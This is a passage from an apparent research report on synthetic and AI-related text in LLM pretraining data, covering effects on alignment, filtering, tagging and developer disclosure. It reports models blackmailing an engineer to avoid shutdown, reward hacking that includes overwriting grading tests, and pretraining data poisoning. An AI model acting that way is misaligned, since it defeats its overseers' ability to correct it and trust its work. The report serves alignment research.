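| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model only slightly favoured the aligned action. Adding misaligned documents did modest harm, raising the rate of misaligned choices by six points on questions that the documents matched and having no effect on the others. Adding aligned documents helped much more, and the benefit carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular problems. Those questions still shared the documents' two-option format and general subject, so they were a fairly easy test of whether a model's behaviour had changed. The researchers trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much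 the results would vary between runs.

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action in 34% of article questions, and the model trained with aligned documents did so in 9%. The gap between them had shrunk from 36 points to 25 but was still large.

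After post-training, the model given misaligned documents was unexpectedly less misaligned than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Bad examples added later in training did have a lasting effect, so self-fulfilling misalignment may depend on when the examples appear as well as how many there are.

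### A filter for subject, not authorship

The blocklist selected documents by subject, regardless of whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, so the fall from 45% to 31% doesn't support removing synthetic text. The blocklist removed a novelist's story about an evil computer and kept a chatbot's article on repotting orchids. The DCLM corpus also predates nearly all chatbot text, so if the filter caused the 14-point fall, it did so almost entirely by removing human-written text.

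The added documents also show that knowing a language model wrote the text isn't enough to tell whether it will make a new model more or less aligned. Language models wrote both sets, but the misaligned documents raised misalignment slightly, while the aligned ones lowered it a great deal. Both sets were created deliberately and repeated a single theme thousands of times, whereas most synthetic pages on the web have nothing to do with how an AI should act.

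Running a detector on a recent crawl would probably remove examples of both aligned and misaligned AI behaviour from a base model's training data. Some generated articles retell stories about AI takeover, while many copied conversations show an assistant answering politely or refusing to help with something harmful. None of the studies here counts how many pages of each kind a crawl contains, so it is unknown whether removing synthetic text would make the next model more aligned, less aligned or neither.

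### When do these traits form?

A model learns to portray bad characters very early. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed four traits through the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. At 17 points, they had the model write as a character with the trait, such as an evil character, and as a character with the opposite trait. They computed a persona vector by subtracting the model's average internal activity in the second role from its average in the first. Kissane and colleagues had computed a refusal direction in much the same way.

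Adding this vector to the model's internal activity while it writes should make the trait stronger. The method worked after only 0.22% of pretraining; before that, the model's writing was too incoherent to test. Vectors from early in pretraining also strengthened the same traits in the finished assistant, which suggests that post-training adjusted existing representations rather than building new ones. The vector for evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end.

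A model trained on a corpus without any synthetic text would still learn to portray evil characters, because human fiction has plenty of villains. Text about AI could change how strongly the model associates evil with assistants, and therefore how likely it is to act that way when cast as one.

Developers might influence that association by starting early. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents in a corpus. A language model wrote the comments, discussing the preceding text in light of a constitution, a written set of principles for the assistant. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only about 0.55% to the training text. The researchers trained some models on them throughout pretraining and others only near the end. All the models then learned to answer users in a similar voice.

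The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the model with comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments, and 18 points less often than a model with no comments. For models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the differences were only about 4 and 2 points. But late comments did help models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

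Tice and colleagues found less reason to start early. Their base models changed most when the documents came late. After post-training, a model that had seen 500 million tokens of aligned documents at the end chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one that had seen about ten times as many throughout. The kind of text may explain the disagreement. Tice and colleagues used third-person accounts of AI systems, and when Minder and colleagues tried third-person comments in a smaller model, it followed the constitution hardly better than an ordinary model. Starting early also no longer improved results on moral dilemmas when post-training used ordinary answers instead of ones in the matching voice.

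### Does the effect survive later training?

A base model's answers matter only if they still affect the assistant that people use. Anthropic studied this in 2025 using reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained pretrained models on generated documents that described Claude either as prone to reward hacking or as never doing it. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%.

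Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects, including attempts to overwrite the tests that grade a program. Some weaker effects remained, such as slightly more reward hacking on everyday tasks. In another experiment, ordinary training first reduced reward-seeking reasoning to very low levels, and the researchers then placed the models in a toy environment that rewarded cheating. Models trained on the documents promoting reward hacking ended up seeking reward much more often than the others. A bad influence from the corpus could therefore go unnoticed until later training encourages it. But Hu and colleagues used between 92 million and 150 million tokens on one theme, which they concede is a large volume compared with what would naturally appear in a model's training data.

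The good effects of synthetic text can also fade with further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 generated documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a model trained on compassionate question-and-answer pairs scored 40%. After both models had trained on 2,500 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000 such examples, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

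The comparison was uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also started from a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues trained base models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this difference may explain why their effect faded. In a side result, documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, while documents that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from the same templates led to 38.4%. The influence of synthetic text may depend on which model wrote it, even when the message is the same, although each figure comes from a single training run.

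#### A failure to generalise

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes the closest attempt to repeat the work of Tice and colleagues on a stronger model. The team made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 of the aligned documents that Tice and colleagues had published, the second on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason on mathematics, coding and similar problems, with no safety training.

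On the original two-option questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than before. The differences shrank further on the textbook questions and mostly disappeared elsewhere. On most tests of chat behaviour, the versions with aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same, and both matched or beat the version with neither. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the version with misaligned documents did better than the version with aligned ones. When the models acted as agents in tests of covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

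OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment failures more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. That would also fit Tice and colleagues' surprising result after post-training. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few or come too late in training. Even so, the experiment is a serious objection to treating the fall from 45% to 9% as a forecast for commercial assistants, because it used a more capable model and more realistic tests.

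#### Anthropic's more favourable result

Two months later, Anthropic reported lasting benefits from a different set of documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They now think safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They believe the model most likely got its ideas about AI characters from science fiction, but they didn't trace the behaviour to particular texts.

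Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI characters cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many showed an assistant handling a difficult conversation well. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the improvement from constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

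Several differences could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI reached different conclusions. Anthropic's documents described a whole character and gave reasons for its behaviour, while OpenAI used short accounts of single decisions. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and may have strengthened what the model learned from the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions. The companies also tested their models differently. Neither has put the other's documents through its own training, so we can't say which difference matters most.

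### Text that someone plants on purpose

People can also try to influence future models by placing text where crawlers will find it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies text that outsiders add to web pages they do not own. Using real crawled pages and simulated additions, it estimates that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry such text through extraction and filtering into a corpus. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's source collection.

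Text that reaches the corpus may still have little influence on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on small amounts of text that favoured one of two rival companies. The base models shifted towards the favoured company, but instruction training removed most of the effect in the larger ones. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The experiment tested opinions about companies, so it doesn't show that planted text could make an assistant deceptive or power-seeking.

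A synthetic-text detector would be an incomplete defence because people can also write propaganda by hand. Graf and colleagues also found that planting text in a page did not significantly change its chances of surviving extraction and quality filtering. A developer would need to look for coordinated or repeated claims, whether a person or a model wrote them.

### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

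A developer worried about the alignment prior can remove bad examples from the corpus or add good ones. Tice and colleagues tested both approaches with the same model design.

| | Removing text about AI | Adding aligned documents |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the training text | About 9% replaced | About 1% added |
| Misaligned choices, article questions | 45% to 31% | 45% to 9% |
| Misaligned choices, textbook questions | 40% to 22% | 40% to 6% |
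| Average on seven ability tests after post-training | 49% to 48% | 49% to 45% (47% if added late) |

Adding aligned documents worked far better than filtering and required a much smaller change to the corpus. Doing both was about as effective as adding the documents alone. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model did worse because its training data contained very few examples of an AI facing a high-stakes decision. The aligned documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they show a model both the temptation and how to respond. The main drawback was reduced ability. When the aligned documents were included throughout training, scores on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%, although some of that drop could be chance variation between runs.

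Minder and colleagues also found little benefit from removal, using a different filter. They trained one model without the documents a classifier had scored as harmful, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. Like the ordinary model, it ranked learning and creativity as its highest values. The models trained with comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, which was closer to the constitution. Removal may still be worthwhile for narrow subjects. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

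Added documents can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the specification that sets out how each should behave. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents described. Like the results from Minder and colleagues, this suggests that good examples work best when a developer designs them together with post-training.

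Good examples in a model's training data do not protect it against the effects of all later training. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as giving risky advice, becomes misaligned much more broadly. Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers, describes the results of later attempts to fix this as modestly positive but not ready for production. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

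Later training can sometimes achieve as much with less text. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which an assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. A developer who can correct an assistant with so little text has less reason to search trillions of tokens for text that might make it misbehave. However, the tests covered only blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

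A developer could still filter synthetic text from the web for other reasons while adding good examples of its own. The developer should run the detector on the crawl before adding those examples, because language models write them too and the detector would be likely to flag them.

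## What do developers do about synthetic text?

Some developers try to keep synthetic text out of their training data, while others add trillions of tokens of it on purpose. Microsoft tries to keep it out. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model with about 1 trillion parameters. The company pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens, none of which it generated with a language model.

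### Removing it

Microsoft's own crawl began with 1.2 trillion pages. Filters for adult content, piracy and other policy violations helped reduce this to 794 billion. The company also used page scores from its own AI-content detector, along with manual inspection, to find domains with extensive AI-generated content, and it dropped those domains entirely. Common Crawl pages went through the same steps. A separate pipeline for science and mathematics pages excluded domains already known for AI-generated content.

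The description of this step includes no cutoff, error rates, number of dropped domains or definition of "extensive". The page counts don't show how much this step alone removed. Manual inspection should protect large human-written sites whose templates trigger false positives, which were a particular problem for Open Pangram. But people can inspect only a limited number of domains, and dropping only whole domains leaves scattered synthetic pages on mostly human sites.

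Other choices in the pipeline work against the filter. For Common Crawl, Microsoft AI kept only the latest version of the page at each address, so a chatbot's rewrite of the orchid article would replace the human original. The web pages run to September 2025, when growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply that about 17% of crawlable pages were synthetic. More than half of the training tokens are code, collected up to June 2025. Microsoft AI describes no detector for model-written code. Its filter for "generated code" uses file names to find files that ordinary programming tools produce automatically.

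The company does use language models to clean some pages, but they can only keep or remove existing passages. This prevents them from adding words of their own, which the tool that corrected old books for Common Corpus could do.

Microsoft gives two reasons for this policy. It wants a model to learn its abilities from human knowledge because it believes that abilities copied from other models are harder to steer and less robust. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* adds that nobody can fully understand a model's behaviour without knowing what shaped it. These are design principles, and the finished model's results are only a loose test of them. The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. A developer can evidently build a strong model without deliberately adding synthetic data to its pretraining corpus, but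 the scores don't show whether removing synthetic web pages helped.

In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek acknowledges that its V3 base model may have acquired knowledge indirectly from OpenAI answers in the web pages it was trained on. The company says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's output in the last phase of pretraining, but it describes no attempt to remove such text from the crawl. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the paper's referees that most other language models were in the same position.

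A year later, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) described a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, from which the company had removed "batched auto-generated and templated content" to reduce the risk of model collapse. It does not describe the filtering method. The quoted phrase could cover old template spam as well as chatbot text, but it would probably not cover a single generated article on a blog.

Microsoft AI says it finds templated pages by reducing each page to its most frequent words and looking for near-duplicates among the reduced versions. This exposes large families of pages that differ only in details. Chatbot-written articles on different subjects vary much more in wording, so this method would probably miss most of them.

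### Adding more

Nvidia, by contrast, deliberately adds synthetic text to its pretraining data. Its Nemotron-CC corpus combines 4.4 trillion tokens of original web text with 1.9 trillion tokens that language models generated, mostly by rephrasing web pages. Nvidia first rephrased only the pages with the highest quality scores. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it used Qwen3 and five prompts to rephrase pages from the next quality tier, taken from 110 Common Crawl snapshots dating from 2013 to mid-2025. The later snapshots already contained articles written by chatbots, so Qwen3 probably rephrased some text that another model had written.

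Nvidia also translated documents from nine languages into English. After training had begun, it found that its quality classifiers were giving high scores to some uninformative translations, including advertisements and everyday conversations. Similarly, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style raised the pages' scores.

Other developers reuse this material. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion training tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) come from Nvidia's published collection. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a corpus that repeats Nvidia's best web pages and synthetic text several times and leaves out Nvidia's large pools of medium-quality web text. One company's choice of prompts and rewriting model can therefore influence models that other organisations build. For example, if Qwen3 often opens paragraphs in a particular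 way, all of these models may learn to do the same.

Some developers generate synthetic text themselves or commission it. The data company DatologyAI produced the synthetic text described in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Niklaus and colleagues released the FinePhrase dataset, which they mix with original web text so that no model trains on synthetic text alone. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), from the Korean company KT, gives the synthetic share of the whole corpus, which is unusual.

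| Corpus or model | Deliberate synthetic text |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC | 1.9 trillion tokens |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2.1 trillion further tokens from the second tier of pages |
| Trinity Large | Over 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text |
| FinePhrase | 486 billion tokens |
| Mi:dm 2.0 | 14.25% of the corpus |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | None in pretraining |

Even detailed reports can leave the share of synthetic text unclear. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that web text made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion training tokens and 38% of the rest, but these figures combine filtered pages with synthetic ones.

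In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the developers trained a nearly finished 8-billion-parameter model for another 10 billion tokens on Nvidia's original web pages, on question-and-answer rewrites of them, or on a mixture. The average scores on six tests were 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%. Training on the original pages gave slightly higher scores on general knowledge (37.6% against 37.0%) and mathematics (44.1% against 42.6%), so the developers used those pages. Differences this small could be due to chance, and a short run at the end of training is weak evidence about a corpus that is largely synthetic from the start.

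### What developers disclose

A developer that says nothing about synthetic text may still filter it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports for filters that remove harmful content. They list ten models whose reports mention no such filter, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They also found that recent reports tend to describe filtering in very general terms and that most developers do not release the programs they used. The survey did not cover synthetic-text filters, so it can't show how common those are. But if developers often leave harm filters out of their reports, even though they have good reason to advertise them, then not mentioning synthetic-text filters is weak evidence that they don't use any.

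*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the questions and the set of companies had changed. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

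The index's questions on synthetic data concern text that a developer generates. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek both available points for naming the sources and purpose of its synthetic data, because the company explained how it made training examples for R1. DeepSeek did not get the point for explaining how it filters its data. A company can therefore score full marks on synthetic data without disclosing anything about the chatbot text in its crawl.

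EU law has a similar gap. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to publish a summary of their training data, using the format in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* lists data scraped from online sources and synthetic data as separate kinds of source. An article that a chatbot wrote and a crawler collected would most naturally count as scraped, and the developer may not know that it is synthetic.

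The template calls for details of how the provider generated synthetic data, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. It also covers data processing, such as respecting copyright reservations and removing illegal content. A synthetic-text filter serves neither purpose, so a provider could probably describe both fully without mentioning such a filter. The Commission asks for less detail about some sources than others, to protect trade secrets. The law requires only a "sufficiently detailed" summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), by researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation, proposes a way to judge whether a summary meets that standard.

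### What to do with a flagged page

#### Drop the page or the site

Dropping pages does little harm when a developer has more text than it can use. Tice and colleagues replaced about 9% of their training text and saw hardly any loss of ability. Microsoft AI trained on only about half of its available general web text, so it could discard many flagged pages and replace them with others. But it repeated its best mathematics text more than five times on average, so dropping any of those pages means repeating the rest more.

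Results also depend on which property the filter selects for. *No Model Required* (2026) describes experiments in which a model was repeatedly trained on generated text. Keeping texts to which the model assigned low probability did not significantly improve the variety of later output, but keeping texts with high entropy, calculated from the text alone, did. The paper also cites a finding that filtering for grammatical acceptability can make collapse worse. Although these were fine-tuning experiments, they are a reason to avoid using fluency or low probability as a substitute for authorship.

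Deleting text can also remove more of the material on some subjects than on others. When Stranisci and Hardmeier filtered Common Crawl pages with a widely used list of offensive words, the filter removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. A developer could run the same check on a synthetic-text detector before using it to delete anything.

Dropping a whole site makes sense when most of its pages are generated, because it also removes pages that the detector missed. If people wrote the site's older pages, developers should drop only the newer ones.

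#### Give it less weight

A developer who is unsure about a page can include it less often, or multiply its contribution to the training loss (the error that training reduces) by a weight below 1. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites work that uses detectors in this way during continued pretraining. Minder and colleagues gave harmful documents a weight of zero for one of their comparison models, so the documents stayed in the training batches but the model did not learn to predict them.

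The table applies different weights to the earlier example of 1,000 English pages, in which Open Pangram flags 238 synthetic pages, misses another 90, and wrongly flags 30 human pages.

| Weight of flagged pages | Synthetic share of the weighted text | Human text lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (keep) | 32.8% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 24.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.25 | 18.7% | 3.3% |
| 0 (drop) | 12.3% | 4.5% |

Halving the weight of flagged pages instead of deleting them gives up most of the benefit of filtering to save about 2% of the human text. In the regression that Dohmatob and colleagues analysed, it would lower the error floor by a factor of only 1.8, compared with seven for deletion. Reduced weight is more attractive on university and government sites, where humans wrote about half of the pages that Open Pangram flags.

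#### Tag it

In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested a method called conditional training. An automatic scorer rated each piece of text, and the researchers put one special token before the good pieces and another before the bad ones. They trained the model on all of the text, then started its output with the "good" token when generating. This cut unwanted output, such as toxic language, by up to a factor of ten, and the model did about as well on other tasks as one trained normally. Pratyush Maini and colleagues used a similar tag for harmful text in their 2025 SafeLM project.

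Both projects tagged text by its content. A developer could use the same method to tag text by authorship, putting a "synthetic" token before every flagged page and a "human" token before the others. The model could then learn facts from a chatbot's article without adopting its style, and perhaps without calling itself ChatGPT. With Open Pangram's errors, 12.3% of the pages tagged as human would still be synthetic, the same share as would remain after deleting the flagged pages, but the developer would lose no human text.

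Tagging is less effective at containing false claims than at controlling style. A model that reads the same error on thousands of tagged pages may repeat it under either tag, because a fact is useful for predicting both kinds of text. The tag's effect also has to last through later training. Minder and colleagues marked their added comments with a special assistant token and found that much of the benefit depended on later training that used the same voice. Tagging suits a developer who mainly wants to control style and also controls post-training.

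#### Rewrite it

Rewriting a flagged page with a model turns it into deliberate synthetic data. The developer then knows which model produced the wording and can vary the prompts, but still doesn't know whether the page's claims are true. Niklaus and colleagues found that rewriting poor pages helped only a little, so rewriting is best for pages with useful information in an unhelpful form. It doesn't help a developer who, like Microsoft, wants a model to learn from human writing.

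#### Keep it

Keeping flagged pages is reasonable where the detector is unreliable. Most of the bilingual pages that Open Pangram flags were written by people, and deleting them would harm a corpus that may already have too little bilingual text. A developer with a very large computing budget also has less reason to filter. Mohri and colleagues add that deliberately generated synthetic data could postpone the point at which unfiltered text becomes the better choice, because it increases the supply of good text. A developer with trillions of rephrased tokens therefore has less need to keep doubtful pages.

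Developers usually decide how to handle synthetic text by training small models on the options, but the results can be misleading for larger runs. Microsoft AI compared a data mixture with extra science and mathematics to one with extra code. The science mixture did better on science text in small models and early in a large run, but the code mixture overtook it about halfway through the large run's 20 trillion tokens. The company suspects the cause was two sources of good but repetitive science text, which made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the code mixture. Articles written by a few popular chatbots could cause the same reversal if they are similarly repetitive, and a small trial would not reveal it.
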